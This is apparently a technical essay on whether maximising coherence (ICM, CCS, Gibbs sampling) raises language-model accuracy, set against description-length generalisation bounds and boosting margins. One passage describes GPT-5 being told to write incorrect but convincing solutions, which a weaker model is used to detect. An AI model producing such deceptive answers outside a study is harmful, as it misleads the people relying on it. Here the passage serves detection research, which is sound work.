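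No ordinary benchmark is built like this, but duplicate questions have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no questions consist of 500 pairs of paraphrases, and a model can identify the pairs but cannot predict the answers better than chance. Then every labelling that gives both questions in a pair the same answer has a mutual predictability of 0 and takes 500 bits to encode.

The same is true of comparisons that appear in both orders. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces ICM and illustrates its score with four statements, including "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse. If a model's predictions relied only on the fact that the statements in each pair are opposites, all four consistent labellings would get a perfect score. The score can distinguish between them only if the predictions also reflect what the model has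 learned about harmlessness.

### The price of simplicity in training accuracy

Even when the description length is exact, a simpler predictor can have a worse guarantee. In the earlier example with 500 labels, shortening the description from 300 bits to 100 reduced the penalty by 0.19, but training accuracy fell by 0.25 (from 0.95 to 0.70), so the guaranteed accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.43. How much training accuracy is worth giving up for a shorter description depends on the number of labels.

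| Labels | Penalty at 300 bits | Penalty at 100 bits | Training accuracy worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.460 | 0.270 | up to 19 points |
| 5,000 | 0.145 | 0.085 | up to 6 points |
| 50,000 | 0.046 | 0.027 | up to 2 points |

With 5,000 labels, the same simplification lowers the guarantee from 0.80 to 0.61. Simplicity is worth most when labels are scarce.

Whether the simplification counts as an improvement also depends on how tight the bound is. With the larger constants that Qiu and colleagues use in Theorem 5.2, it does, because the guarantee at 500 labels rises from 0.17 to 0.25. Both versions of the bound are valid, and neither determines which predictor is more accurate. Maximising the looser version will lose accuracy that maximising the tighter version would have kept.

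Giving every question the same label is the extreme case. Wen and colleagues note that this can inflate mutual predictability, and ICM includes a consistency check to exclude it.

Maximising coherence can lead to the same result, even under a prior that knows a lot about the subject. Take 1,000 questions, half with the answer "yes", and a Bayesian model that divides its weight equally between two hypotheses:

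- The answers follow the facts, and each correct answer independently has probability 0.9.
- The answers have nothing to do with the facts and follow some fixed ratio of "yes" to "no", with all ratios equally likely.

Under the ratio hypothesis, 1,000 identical answers have a probability of 1/1,001, so "yes" everywhere takes about 11 bits, including one bit for the halved weight. The true answers take about 153 bits, nearly all of them from a factor of 0.9 for each of the 1,000 questions. The most coherent policy therefore gives the same answer everywhere and has an accuracy of 50%. With 500 labels in the objective, the true answers have the better guarantee, at 0.67 compared with 0.39 for "yes" everywhere.

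### Labels

N counts only labelled questions, and at N = 0 the penalty is infinite, however short the description. With only a few labels, the bound is still too loose to be useful. A predictor of 300 bits needs 106 labels before the bound on its generalisation gap drops below 1. If it fits every label, it needs 424 before its guaranteed accuracy reaches 50%.

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is one method that relies on consistency alone. It searches a language model's internal activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite values. Without labels, its objective does not determine which end of that direction means "true". Choosing the wrong end swaps every answer, so an accuracy of 90% becomes 10%.

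Researchers who evaluate CCS use the true labels to choose between its two possible directions. Wen and colleagues report the higher of the two accuracies. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, pick the direction that better ranks true statements above false ones. A handful of labels would usually be enough to make this choice, but consistency alone is not.

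### A prior that comes before the sample

Giving a rule a weight of 1 after it has fitted the sample invalidates the bound, as with the coin-toss rules. Sterkenburg discusses this trick as a version of the "subfamily problem" from the philosophy of science. The trick fails because the guarantee concerns the probability, before the sample is drawn, that some predictor with a large weight will fit it by luck, and building the prior afterwards makes such a fit certain.

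Benchmark contamination, where a model's pretraining data include the questions and answers later used to evaluate it, can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose a field has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, half of them with the answer "yes", and someone publishes the answers to a random 500. A language model memorises them in pretraining. A policy that gives the published answers to those 500 questions and "yes" to all the others might then take only 15 bits to encode under this model, because the memorised answers add almost no bits. If the same 500 questions serve as the labelled sample, training accuracy is 100% and the bound appears to guarantee at least 88% accuracy across the field, but the true accuracy is about 52%. Under a model that was not trained on the answers, the policy would take roughly 500 bits more, and the bound would correctly guarantee at least 40%.

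The violation is that the prior depends on the sample, so it matters what leaked. If the answers to all 10,000 questions leaked, the bound is still valid for accuracy on those 10,000, because the prior doesn't depend on which 500 questions are randomly drawn. But the guarantee then covers a model's ability to recall an answer key, and it can't support any claim about new questions.

Wen and colleagues could not check for contamination directly, because Meta has not released the pretraining data of the Llama models they used. They give several reasons to worry less:

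- Without examples in the prompt, the models' accuracy was close to chance (48% on grade-school mathematics, 50% on comparing assistant responses and 60% on common misconceptions).
- They had also turned the mathematics and misconception questions into a different format.
- The data for their experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet were not in that model's pretraining corpus.

The low initial accuracy is weak evidence against memorisation, since ICM is meant to bring out knowledge that plain prompting misses, which could include memorised answers. Changing the format does not help much either, because a model that has memorised the answer to a problem can also use it to judge a proposed solution. The argument about Claude is much stronger, but it applies only to that experiment.

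Labels collected after the model's pretraining avoid the problem. Another remedy is to split the labelled data, build the prior from one part and compute the bound on the other. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that this often gives nearly the same guarantee as training on the first part and using the second as an ordinary test set.

### Labelled and target questions from one distribution

A generalisation bound does not apply to data from a different distribution than the training data. Experts disagree about how often real data meet the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg cites Peter Grünwald, who thinks the assumption may be quite realistic in some settings, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical.

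In practice, people label the questions they can answer. Suppose that half of a large set of questions are easy and that all 500 labels come from that half. A policy of 100 bits gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Its training accuracy is 100% and the formula gives a guarantee of 73%, but its accuracy on the whole set is 50%. More labels from the easy half would raise the guarantee without raising the accuracy.

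Easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy labelled tasks in the hope of better answers on hard ones, violates this condition by design. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a model's activations for statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Such transfer can evidently work, but labels for number comparisons don't guarantee it.

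Coherence methods face this risk when their unlabelled questions come from a niche that the labelled data barely cover. Qiu and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can then be arbitrarily large. Optimisation can also cause a shift by itself, as when a model trains against a learned reward.

### Does the pretrained model already contain the labels?

Qiu and colleagues defend label-free methods against much of this criticism by treating the pretraining data as the supervision. They deny that maximising coherence will lead to just any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that the pretraining data contain many true statements, so answers that contradict them are hard to predict and take more bits to encode.

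This is a good reason to expect true answers to have short descriptions. If pretraining cuts the description of the true answers from 1,000 bits to 153, the guarantee for them at 500 labels rises from 17% to 67%. But pretraining does not make N greater than zero. The same data can't both shape the prior and test the predictor, so to count pretraining data as the labelled sample, one would have to measure every description length under a prior from before pretraining. One would also have to show that the text was a random draw from the target questions.

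Qiu and colleagues state how truthful the prior has to be. The true answers must take fewer bits than a policy drawn at random from the prior takes on average, though they need not be the most likely answer to every question. The model with two hypotheses meets this requirement, since a random policy takes about 600 bits on average and the true answers take 153. But a search by coherence alone returns the policy with the shortest description, which here answers "yes" to every question and takes 11 bits. The requirement is therefore not sufficient for such a search.

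A pretrained model also contains many sets of labels. Wen and colleagues designed a task to be impossible without supervision by always labelling the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two. ICM did no better than guessing because this preference was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

Canavan and colleagues studied a less artificial case, using political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness. They did not test ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. The political labels may be at least as coherent as the factual ones, and one cannot tell from a short description which set someone wanted.

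Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can stay hidden when nobody has labels for the real task. A modest number of labels would expose the worst failures. If a policy was chosen without labels, its accuracy on 100 randomly drawn labelled questions is within 14 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish an accuracy of 50% from one of 90%.

### Two opposed priors

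If all six conditions hold, a shorter description gives a better guarantee for the same training accuracy. This does not mean that simple answers are more likely to be true, as comparing two priors shows.

The teacher who predicts exam results from homework grades could use either of two priors, both fixed in advance. One assigns about 7 bits to each plain rule, such as "pass if the average is at least 60", and 300 to certain convoluted rules. The other assigns about 7 bits to each of a short list of those convoluted rules and 300 to the plain ones. With 500 labels, the guarantee for a rule that is always right depends on which prior the teacher uses.

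| Rule that is always right | Guarantee under the plain prior | Guarantee under the opposed prior |
|---|---|---|
| A plain rule | 91% | 54% |
| A convoluted rule on the list | 54% | 91% |

All four guarantees are valid. The high ones come from the prior that happens to suit the facts, and the theorem does not determine which prior that is. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David: "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". A short description improves the guarantee because few predictors can have one, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the sample by luck. Any equally small set of predictors would work as well, provided that someone picks it before seeing the sample.

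A plain rule and a convoluted rule from the list could both fit all 500 labels. If both priors were fixed beforehand, both bounds hold together with probability at least 90%. When they do, each rule has a true error of at most 9%, so the two disagree about at most 18% of students. The bounds give no reason to prefer the plain rule.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar point about a theorem that Blumer and colleagues published under the title "Occam's Razor". The theorem does not require individual hypotheses to be simple, and it gives no reason to choose simple hypotheses over complex ones that fit equally well.

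Philosophers draw different conclusions from this. John Norton, whom Sterkenburg discusses, holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject, so a preference for simple rules works only where those facts favour it. Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees depend on the choice of prior but defends preferring simple rules as a strategy. Anyone who wants a guarantee when choosing from a very rich set of predictors has to order them in some way beforehand and trade fit against that order. This can be sensible even if the truth is complex, since a larger sample can justify a more complex choice.

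Sterkenburg's defence applies to coherence when coherence is used as a penalty alongside training accuracy, because the labels can then correct for a prior that doesn't fit the facts. A method that maximises coherence alone has no such correction. Its accuracy depends on a background fact of the kind Norton describes, that the answers a pretrained model can most easily predict together are also the true ones.

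## Does maximising coherence raise accuracy in experiments?

On several standard benchmarks, the answers that a pretrained model can most easily predict together are mostly true, and methods that search for such answers raise accuracy by a wide margin. However, maximising coherence may not be the cause of this gain. Simpler methods that never compute a coherence score achieve most of it, and in some settings the highest-scoring answers are no more accurate than guesses.

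None of these experiments tests the three steps separately, which would require measuring the description length, the bound computed from it, and the accuracy for the same set of answers. The experiments report accuracy but no bound, so they mostly test only whether raising the score reduces errors.

An informative bound would also have been hard to get. For two of their tasks, Wen and colleagues had 2,560 training items to mark true or false. Even if ICM's labels had matched 500 ground-truth labels drawn at random, the guaranteed accuracy would have exceeded 50% only if all 2,560 labels could be encoded in fewer than about 355 bits. That requires a typical probability of at least 0.91 for each label given the ones before it.

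### How ICM searches for labels

ICM needs a pretrained language model and a set of claims to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It looks for the labels with the highest value of

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a weight, usually 50. The second term is there because mutual predictability alone rewards giving every claim the same label. The rules that define a contradiction are simple. Two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right, and A and B can't each be better than the other.

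With 2,560 claims there are 2^2560 possible sets of labels, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, with all the current labels in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent way to label the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
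4. If U has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label, so that early mistakes can be corrected.

This is a form of simulated annealing, a standard search technique that often accepts changes that lower the score early on, but rarely does later. With the published settings and natural logarithms, a change that lowers mutual predictability by 0.1 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 2% chance at the thousandth.

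Each new label adds its log-probability, which is never positive, to the sum. If there are no contradictions, a new label therefore raises U only if it increases the total log-probability of the existing labels by more than its own log-probability lowers the sum. Wen and colleagues found that a large α can make the search reject new labels too often. When the search ran slowly, they reduced α to 20 or 30 without looking at any validation data.

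### Results on benchmarks and on Claude

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models on four tasks. In GSM8K-verification, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and in TruthfulQA, whether an answer repeats a common misconception. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two assistant responses. In the fourth task, it identifies which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percentage accuracy, on separate test items, of models trained on each kind of label. The last column gives the accuracy of CCS, which searches a model's activations for consistency.

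| Task | Human-made or true labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

The baseline for Alpaca is crowdsourced labels, with one annotator per item. For the other three tasks, it is the benchmark's true labels, and ICM came within about a percentage point of that baseline on each. On the gender task, five human annotators averaged 60% on a sample of 100 test pairs, compared with 80% for ICM. People could not have taught the model this skill by labelling examples, so it must have come from pretraining.

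In their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of responses without human input, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet by reinforcement learning. A stronger reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored this assistant about level with one trained on production-grade human labels. The assistant trained without human labels was better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. As a judge of responses, the unsupervised reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. Part of the gap came from two hard test sets, on which most of the reward models were near chance but the one trained on human labels reached 66%.

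The Claude experiment used a different algorithm, because the original needs all the labelled examples to fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues split the data into parts, fine-tuned a model on the labels of all parts but one, and used it to relabel the remaining part. They repaired contradictions by trusting the most confident label in each group. This version has no annealing and never computes U to decide whether to keep a change, so it is closer to bootstrapping than to the search described above. The result is good evidence that a model can be trained on its own labels, but weaker evidence that maximising a score raises accuracy.

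### Where the score and accuracy part

Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without the rule against contradictions. On Alpaca, the search almost always ended with every claim given the same label. Such labels have a short description, but they are right exactly half the time because each pair of responses appears in both orders. On TruthfulQA this collapse was rare, and removing the rule lowered accuracy only moderately.

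A consistency rule can't help if the model's most coherent labels concern something other than what the user wants, as with the poems about the sun.

The search is less sensitive to unlucky initial labels. When Wen and colleagues started with all the labels wrong on TruthfulQA, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately. Later steps can change the initial labels, provided the model knows enough about the subject.

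### Simpler explanations for the gains

Any of ICM's several components could be responsible for its results. To separate their effects, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested methods that leave out the score (*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, 2026). The team included Fabien Roger, a co-author of the ICM paper, and Tianyi Qiu, who led the work on coherence theory.

Their simplest method puts a few examples with random labels into the prompt. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model the task and the answer format. A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. They combined this with a consistency rule between rounds. For each method, the table gives the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and one that learned from true labels.

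| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with a consistency rule | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a point of accuracy with truly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with true labels, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap.

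At least half of the gain from prompting doesn't require coherence, because random labels, which nobody has optimised for anything, produce that much. The rest could come from coherence. Defenders of the coherence account can argue that bootstrapping is a form of coherence maximisation. Qiu and colleagues treat it as an approximation of one, and Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it may raise mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label is likely under the model given the others. Measuring the score of each method's final labels would help to settle this, but Shrivastava and colleagues compare only the methods' accuracy.

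They also found that the TruthfulQA results are flawed because the consistency rule uses the true labels. Two answers to the same question must get the same label if their true labels agree and opposite labels if they differ, so each question has only two possible labellings, one entirely right and one entirely wrong. For example, four of the answers about the largest European city that is not a capital are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the rule forces all four to be labelled true or all four to be labelled false. A model that labels one of them correctly must therefore label the others correctly too. ICM's 90.9% on this task is therefore partly supervised, and the size of the effect is unknown.

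The match with true labels may also depend on using small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly ten points. Their unsupervised methods gained less, mostly nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. They did not test ICM at this scale. They argue that a large set of true labels teaches the model something new, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out what it already knows.

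### Attempts to repeat ICM

ICM's results have been hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues used the published code, with settings the original team confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, which is close to chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

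This looks like over-optimisation, but the plot shows accuracy, not the score U. U may have kept rising while accuracy fell, or the search may have got stuck among low-scoring labels. Either way, a user without true labels could not have known when to stop.

The later *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) had more success using ICM to predict the views and preferences of different groups and personas. With ICM-labelled examples in the prompt, accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, was 71.7%, compared with 71.2% with true labels. On two other datasets, accuracy was 81.9% with ICM labels against 81.0% with true labels, and 78.7% against 79.2%. On a fourth, where open-ended answers are rated on how well they represent different views, ICM labels scored 4.29 and true labels 4.44.

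As a control, the study used "accuracy-matched" labels, which contain as many errors as ICM's labels but are less coherent. They worked less well as examples than ICM's. Wen and colleagues had found the same on their benchmarks, using true labels with random errors added.

These controls rule out the idea that the models simply tolerate noisy labels. They also give the best evidence that coherence itself matters, because they show that a coherent set of examples is a better prompt than an incoherent set of equal accuracy. ICM's mistakes tend to fall where the model's interpretation of the task differs from the official one, so the examples still illustrate one clear rule. Random mistakes also fall on easy cases, where a wrong label obscures the rule. Because the controls hold accuracy fixed, they don't show that making labels more coherent makes them more accurate.

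### Gibbs sampling on school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues tested their own method, Gibbs sampling, with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on GSM8K problems that require a worked solution. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, each with its own set of 100 problems. In every round, the method keeps a random share of the current solutions as examples, and the model redraws the rest with those examples in the prompt. Keeping 25 and redrawing 75 gave the best results.

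Accuracy on the 100 problems averaged 24.9% at the start and 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9% and came, on average, at round 20. That peak is partly luck, because it uses only the highest of each run's scores, so the ten-point gap between it and the final figure need not mean that accuracy rose steeply and then fell. If a run's underlying accuracy stayed at 35.6%, and each round's score varied as much as 100 independent trials with that chance of success, the best of 40 rounds would average about 46%.

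The reported standard error implies that the peak rounds had a standard deviation of about 16. If the peaks had been spread evenly over the 40 rounds, the standard deviation would have been under 12. Many runs must therefore have peaked near the start and many near the end, so round 20 is not a typical peak.

The right check is to average all the runs at each round and then find the peak. Qiu and colleagues tabulate these averages for a rerun of the experiment, which also measured accuracy on 200 problems that were never in the prompt.

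| Accuracy in the rerun | Start | Peak of the mean curve | Round 40 | Average of each run's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 problems | 23.3% | 45.7% (round 30) | 44.9% | 56.2% |
| 200 held-out problems | 30.5% | 39.3% (round 24) | 38.1% | 46.6% |

The mean curve levels off after its peak, falling by only about one point, but individual runs may still have declined. In the first experiment, the standard deviation between runs grew from about 5 points to 8, which could mean that some got worse while others kept improving. The rerun finished nine points higher than the first experiment with nominally the same set-up, and Qiu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

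Held-out accuracy rose by about eight points, so the improvement is not confined to the problems whose solutions the method redraws. But a larger gain on those problems did not bring a larger held-out gain. When the model kept 85 solutions and redrew only 15, accuracy on the 100 problems rose by 17.0 points instead of 21.6, while held-out accuracy rose by 9.5 instead of 7.7.

The experiment is a weak test of the theory because it tracks accuracy over the rounds but doesn't report coherence. The gains could come from higher coherence, or from examples that show the model how to lay out a solution and state a final number. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model on GSM8K with its own prompts. That figure isn't strictly comparable, but it suggests the method recovers ability the model already had.

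The bound could not have been informative here, because 100 labels allow 283 bits, or under three bits per worked solution, and a few sentences of arithmetic take far more than that.

### Collapse and drift

The published runs used a modified sampler. In preliminary runs, where each new solution depended only on the current examples, Qiu and colleagues saw much larger differences between runs and occasional mode collapse, in which the solutions settle into a narrow pattern. They suspect the earlier sampler was moving towards solutions with high coherence and low accuracy.

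They responded by drawing each new solution with equal probability from the current context or from the starting one. This made collapse less frequent and the runs more consistent, but it also meant the method maximised coherence less strictly. About half of the redrawn solutions ignore everything the search has found, so the theorem that Gibbs sampling favours coherent answers no longer applies as stated.

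In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 16 questions, twelve scientific and four from people in emotional distress. The style of the scientific answers gradually shifted towards that of the emotional ones, which hardly changed. The model eventually answered a question about how photosynthesis works with talk of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the set-up as lightly cherry-picked. Two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results.

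Description length may explain the drift. Whether a free-text answer is right or wrong accounts for at most one bit, whereas its wording can account for hundreds. Giving all 16 answers the same style saves bits on every sentence, so a search for coherent text can save many more bits through uniform style than through correct facts. Yes-or-no labels have no style to optimise, which may be partly why ICM's benchmarks look better. However, the experiment measured only style, so it does not establish that the answers became less accurate.

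### Coherence as a measure of truth

Two further experiments by Qiu and colleagues measure the coherence of existing answers without optimising it. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, and was also told to write incorrect but convincing ones. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too weak to solve the problems, then assigned probabilities to the solutions. The deceptive solutions had higher log-probabilities individually, but the honest ones increased one another's predictability more, measured as the log-probability of the whole group minus the sum of the separate log-probabilities.

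The coherence score in the theorems is the gain plus the sum of the separate log-probabilities. In this experiment, one of these parts favoured the honest solutions and the other favoured the deceptive ones. The experiment therefore supports the gain rather than coherence, the score that equals minus the description length. It does not show whether the honest or the deceptive solutions had the higher coherence, whether the gain would detect deception that nobody had asked for, or whether the gain would still work if solutions were optimised against it.

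The other experiment compares priors. According to the theory, the prior should be close to the process that generates true answers, so Qiu and colleagues tested three kinds of Qwen3 model as priors: base models with pretraining only, chat models tuned to human preferences, and reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. They used these priors to score the coherence of eight other models' responses to open-ended research questions, then correlated each model's coherence with its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. As the prior model grew larger, agreement with the ratings improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models.

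That order fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the ratings reflect what voters like as well as what is true.

### Stress tests

The usual benchmarks suit unsupervised methods because their training sets are balanced, every item has a definite answer, and no feature of the data is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages and found no method that did well on all of them.

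The experiments used bootstrapped prompting without a consistency rule in place of ICM, so the results apply to ICM only by analogy. The other methods were classifiers on a model's internal activations. Some used CCS, some used the direction along which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of a statement differ most, some learned from an easy labelled task, and others combined several of these approaches.

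One test added distracting features to GSM8K problems, each paired with a correct and an incorrect solution. Adding a statement to the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Unusual punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Accuracy seems to fall further when the feature is more prominent to the model, as one would expect of methods that look for the most prominent pattern.

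When the prompt asked which political statements were correct, the answers from bootstrapped prompting followed political leaning, as did those from nearly all the other methods. On a set of online comments, bootstrapped prompting did better and followed the prompt. The other methods matched toxicity labels at least about as well as sexual explicitness labels, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

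Training on an unbalanced set did less harm than expected when all the mathematics solutions in it were incorrect. Classifiers trained on these solutions without labels did as well as those trained on a balanced set, or better, but they did much worse when all the solutions were correct. Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and it had learned from number comparisons instead of this training set.

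The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. An ideal method would give the mathematics solutions confident scores and every opinion a middling one. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from differences among the mathematics solutions. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike and approaches 100% in the ideal case. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. Coherence also fails to separate the two kinds of claim, because a deterministic policy must choose an answer for every question. A bound on the error is meaningless for questions that have no right answer.

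## Does lowering the bound lower the error?

Lowering a bound on the true error guarantees an improvement only if the new bound lies below the old predictor's true error, and in practice bounds rarely fall that far. In experiments with boosting and with merged neural networks, a bound sometimes went down while the error went up, though in a few cases the bound was low enough to guarantee an improvement.

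### When a lower bound guarantees an improvement

Call the distance between a predictor's bound and its true error the slack. When a new predictor replaces an old one,

change in true error = change in bound − change in slack

The error therefore falls only if the bound falls by more than the slack does. Anyone with the labelled sample can calculate the bound, but measuring the slack requires knowing the true error. Without it, we know only that the slack is not negative when the bound holds, so the new error is at most the new bound.

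Suppose a predictor already in use has a true error of 20%, known from years of records, and a possible replacement gets 5% of 500 labelled training examples wrong. We can be 95% confident that the replacement is better if the bound on the gap between its training error and true error is below 15 points, which requires a description of at most 27 bits. If the description is 100 bits and the training error is the same, the bound on the true error is 32%, so the replacement could be better or worse than the old predictor. Guaranteeing an improvement at 100 bits, with the same confidence, would take about 1,620 labelled examples.

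If the old predictor's true error is unknown, a lower limit on it can be used instead. A two-sided bound gives this limit as the training error minus the bound on the gap between training and true error. For a 300-bit predictor that gets 5% of 500 examples wrong, the limit is below zero. No upper bound on a replacement's error can be that low, so the comparison can't guarantee an improvement, however good the replacement is.

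### Margins as a proxy for simplicity

The longest-running debate about step 3 concerns boosting, which combines many weak predictors into one strong one. The weak predictors are usually small decision trees, which apply a series of tests to an input and give an answer at the end of each branch. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, starts by giving every training example the same weight. Each round then has three steps.

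1. Train a tree on the weighted examples and compute its weighted error ε.
2. Give the tree a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
3. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by e^α and of each example it got right by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

A tree with a weighted error of 30% gets a vote of 0.42. The examples it got wrong then make up exactly half of the total weight, so they have more influence on how the next tree is trained. The final predictor gives the answer with the largest total vote.

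Each round makes this predictor larger, and an early bound by Freund and Schapire grows with the square root of the number of rounds, yet the test error (the share of mistakes on held-out examples) often keeps falling. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) ran AdaBoost on a benchmark of printed letters. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds, AdaBoost made no mistakes on the training examples and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the trees had more than two million nodes between them and the bound had risen, but the test error had fallen to 3.1%.

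Schapire and colleagues explained this with margins. With two possible answers, the margin of a training example is the share of the vote for the right answer minus the share for the wrong one. If trees with 80% of the vote are right, the margin is 0.6. On the letters, the training error stayed at zero between five rounds and 100, but the votes became more decisive. The share of training examples with a margin below 0.5 fell from 7.7% to zero.

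Their theorem covers every weighted vote at once. With high probability, for every threshold θ above zero,

true error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + O( √( ln N · ln|H| / (θ²N) ) )

N is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of trees the method can choose from, and the O hides a constant and a small term for the confidence level. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound.

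The proof shows that a vote with large margins can be approximated by a simpler one. Suppose we draw K trees at random, in proportion to their votes, and give each an equal vote. If K is about 8·ln N/θ², the smaller vote is within θ/2 of the original on nearly every example, so it gives the same answer wherever the margin was at least θ. Listing the K trees takes K·log2|H| bits, however many trees the original vote had. Because K is proportional to 1/θ², doubling the margins cuts the number of bits to a quarter.

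The resulting bound is very loose. With 1,000 examples and only 1,024 possible trees, a margin of 0.5 on every example requires K = 221 trees and 2,210 bits, which limits the gap to 0.88. At a margin of 0.25, the limit exceeds 1. Real sets of trees are far larger. Schapire and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too loose for quantitative predictions and offer them as a qualitative explanation.

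### Larger margins, more errors

The statistician Leo Breiman put the explanation to a direct test. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, proved a sharper bound that depends on the smallest margin of any training example, θ̂:

true error ≤ O( ln N · ln|H| / (θ̂²N) )

This bound has no square root, so it shrinks faster as the sample grows. Breiman then built an algorithm, arc-gv, to make the smallest margin as large as possible. It works like AdaBoost but subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from each tree's vote, where ρ is the smallest margin so far. If ρ is 0.2, a tree with a weighted error of 30% gets a vote of 0.22 instead of 0.42.

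*Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen, 2019) reports that in one of Breiman's experiments, arc-gv had larger margins than AdaBoost on 98% of the training data. But arc-gv's test error was higher in almost every comparison, and Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the comparison on five data sets. Like Breiman, they gave every tree 16 leaves (end points) so that neither algorithm could use larger trees. The table gives averages after 500 rounds, over ten random splits of the data. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path through it.

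| Data set | Test error: AdaBoost | Test error: arc-gv | Smallest margin: AdaBoost | Smallest margin: arc-gv | Depth: AdaBoost | Depth: arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
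| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had larger smallest margins and more test errors on all five data sets, but it also built deeper trees. There are many more ways to arrange 16 leaves in a deep tree than in a shallow one, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger set H. Reyzin and Schapire also found that its individual trees had larger gaps between training and test error on every data set (4.1 points against 3.5 on breast cancer, for example). They argue that arc-gv achieved its larger margins by using more complex trees, which increases another part of the bound, so its poor results do not contradict the theory.

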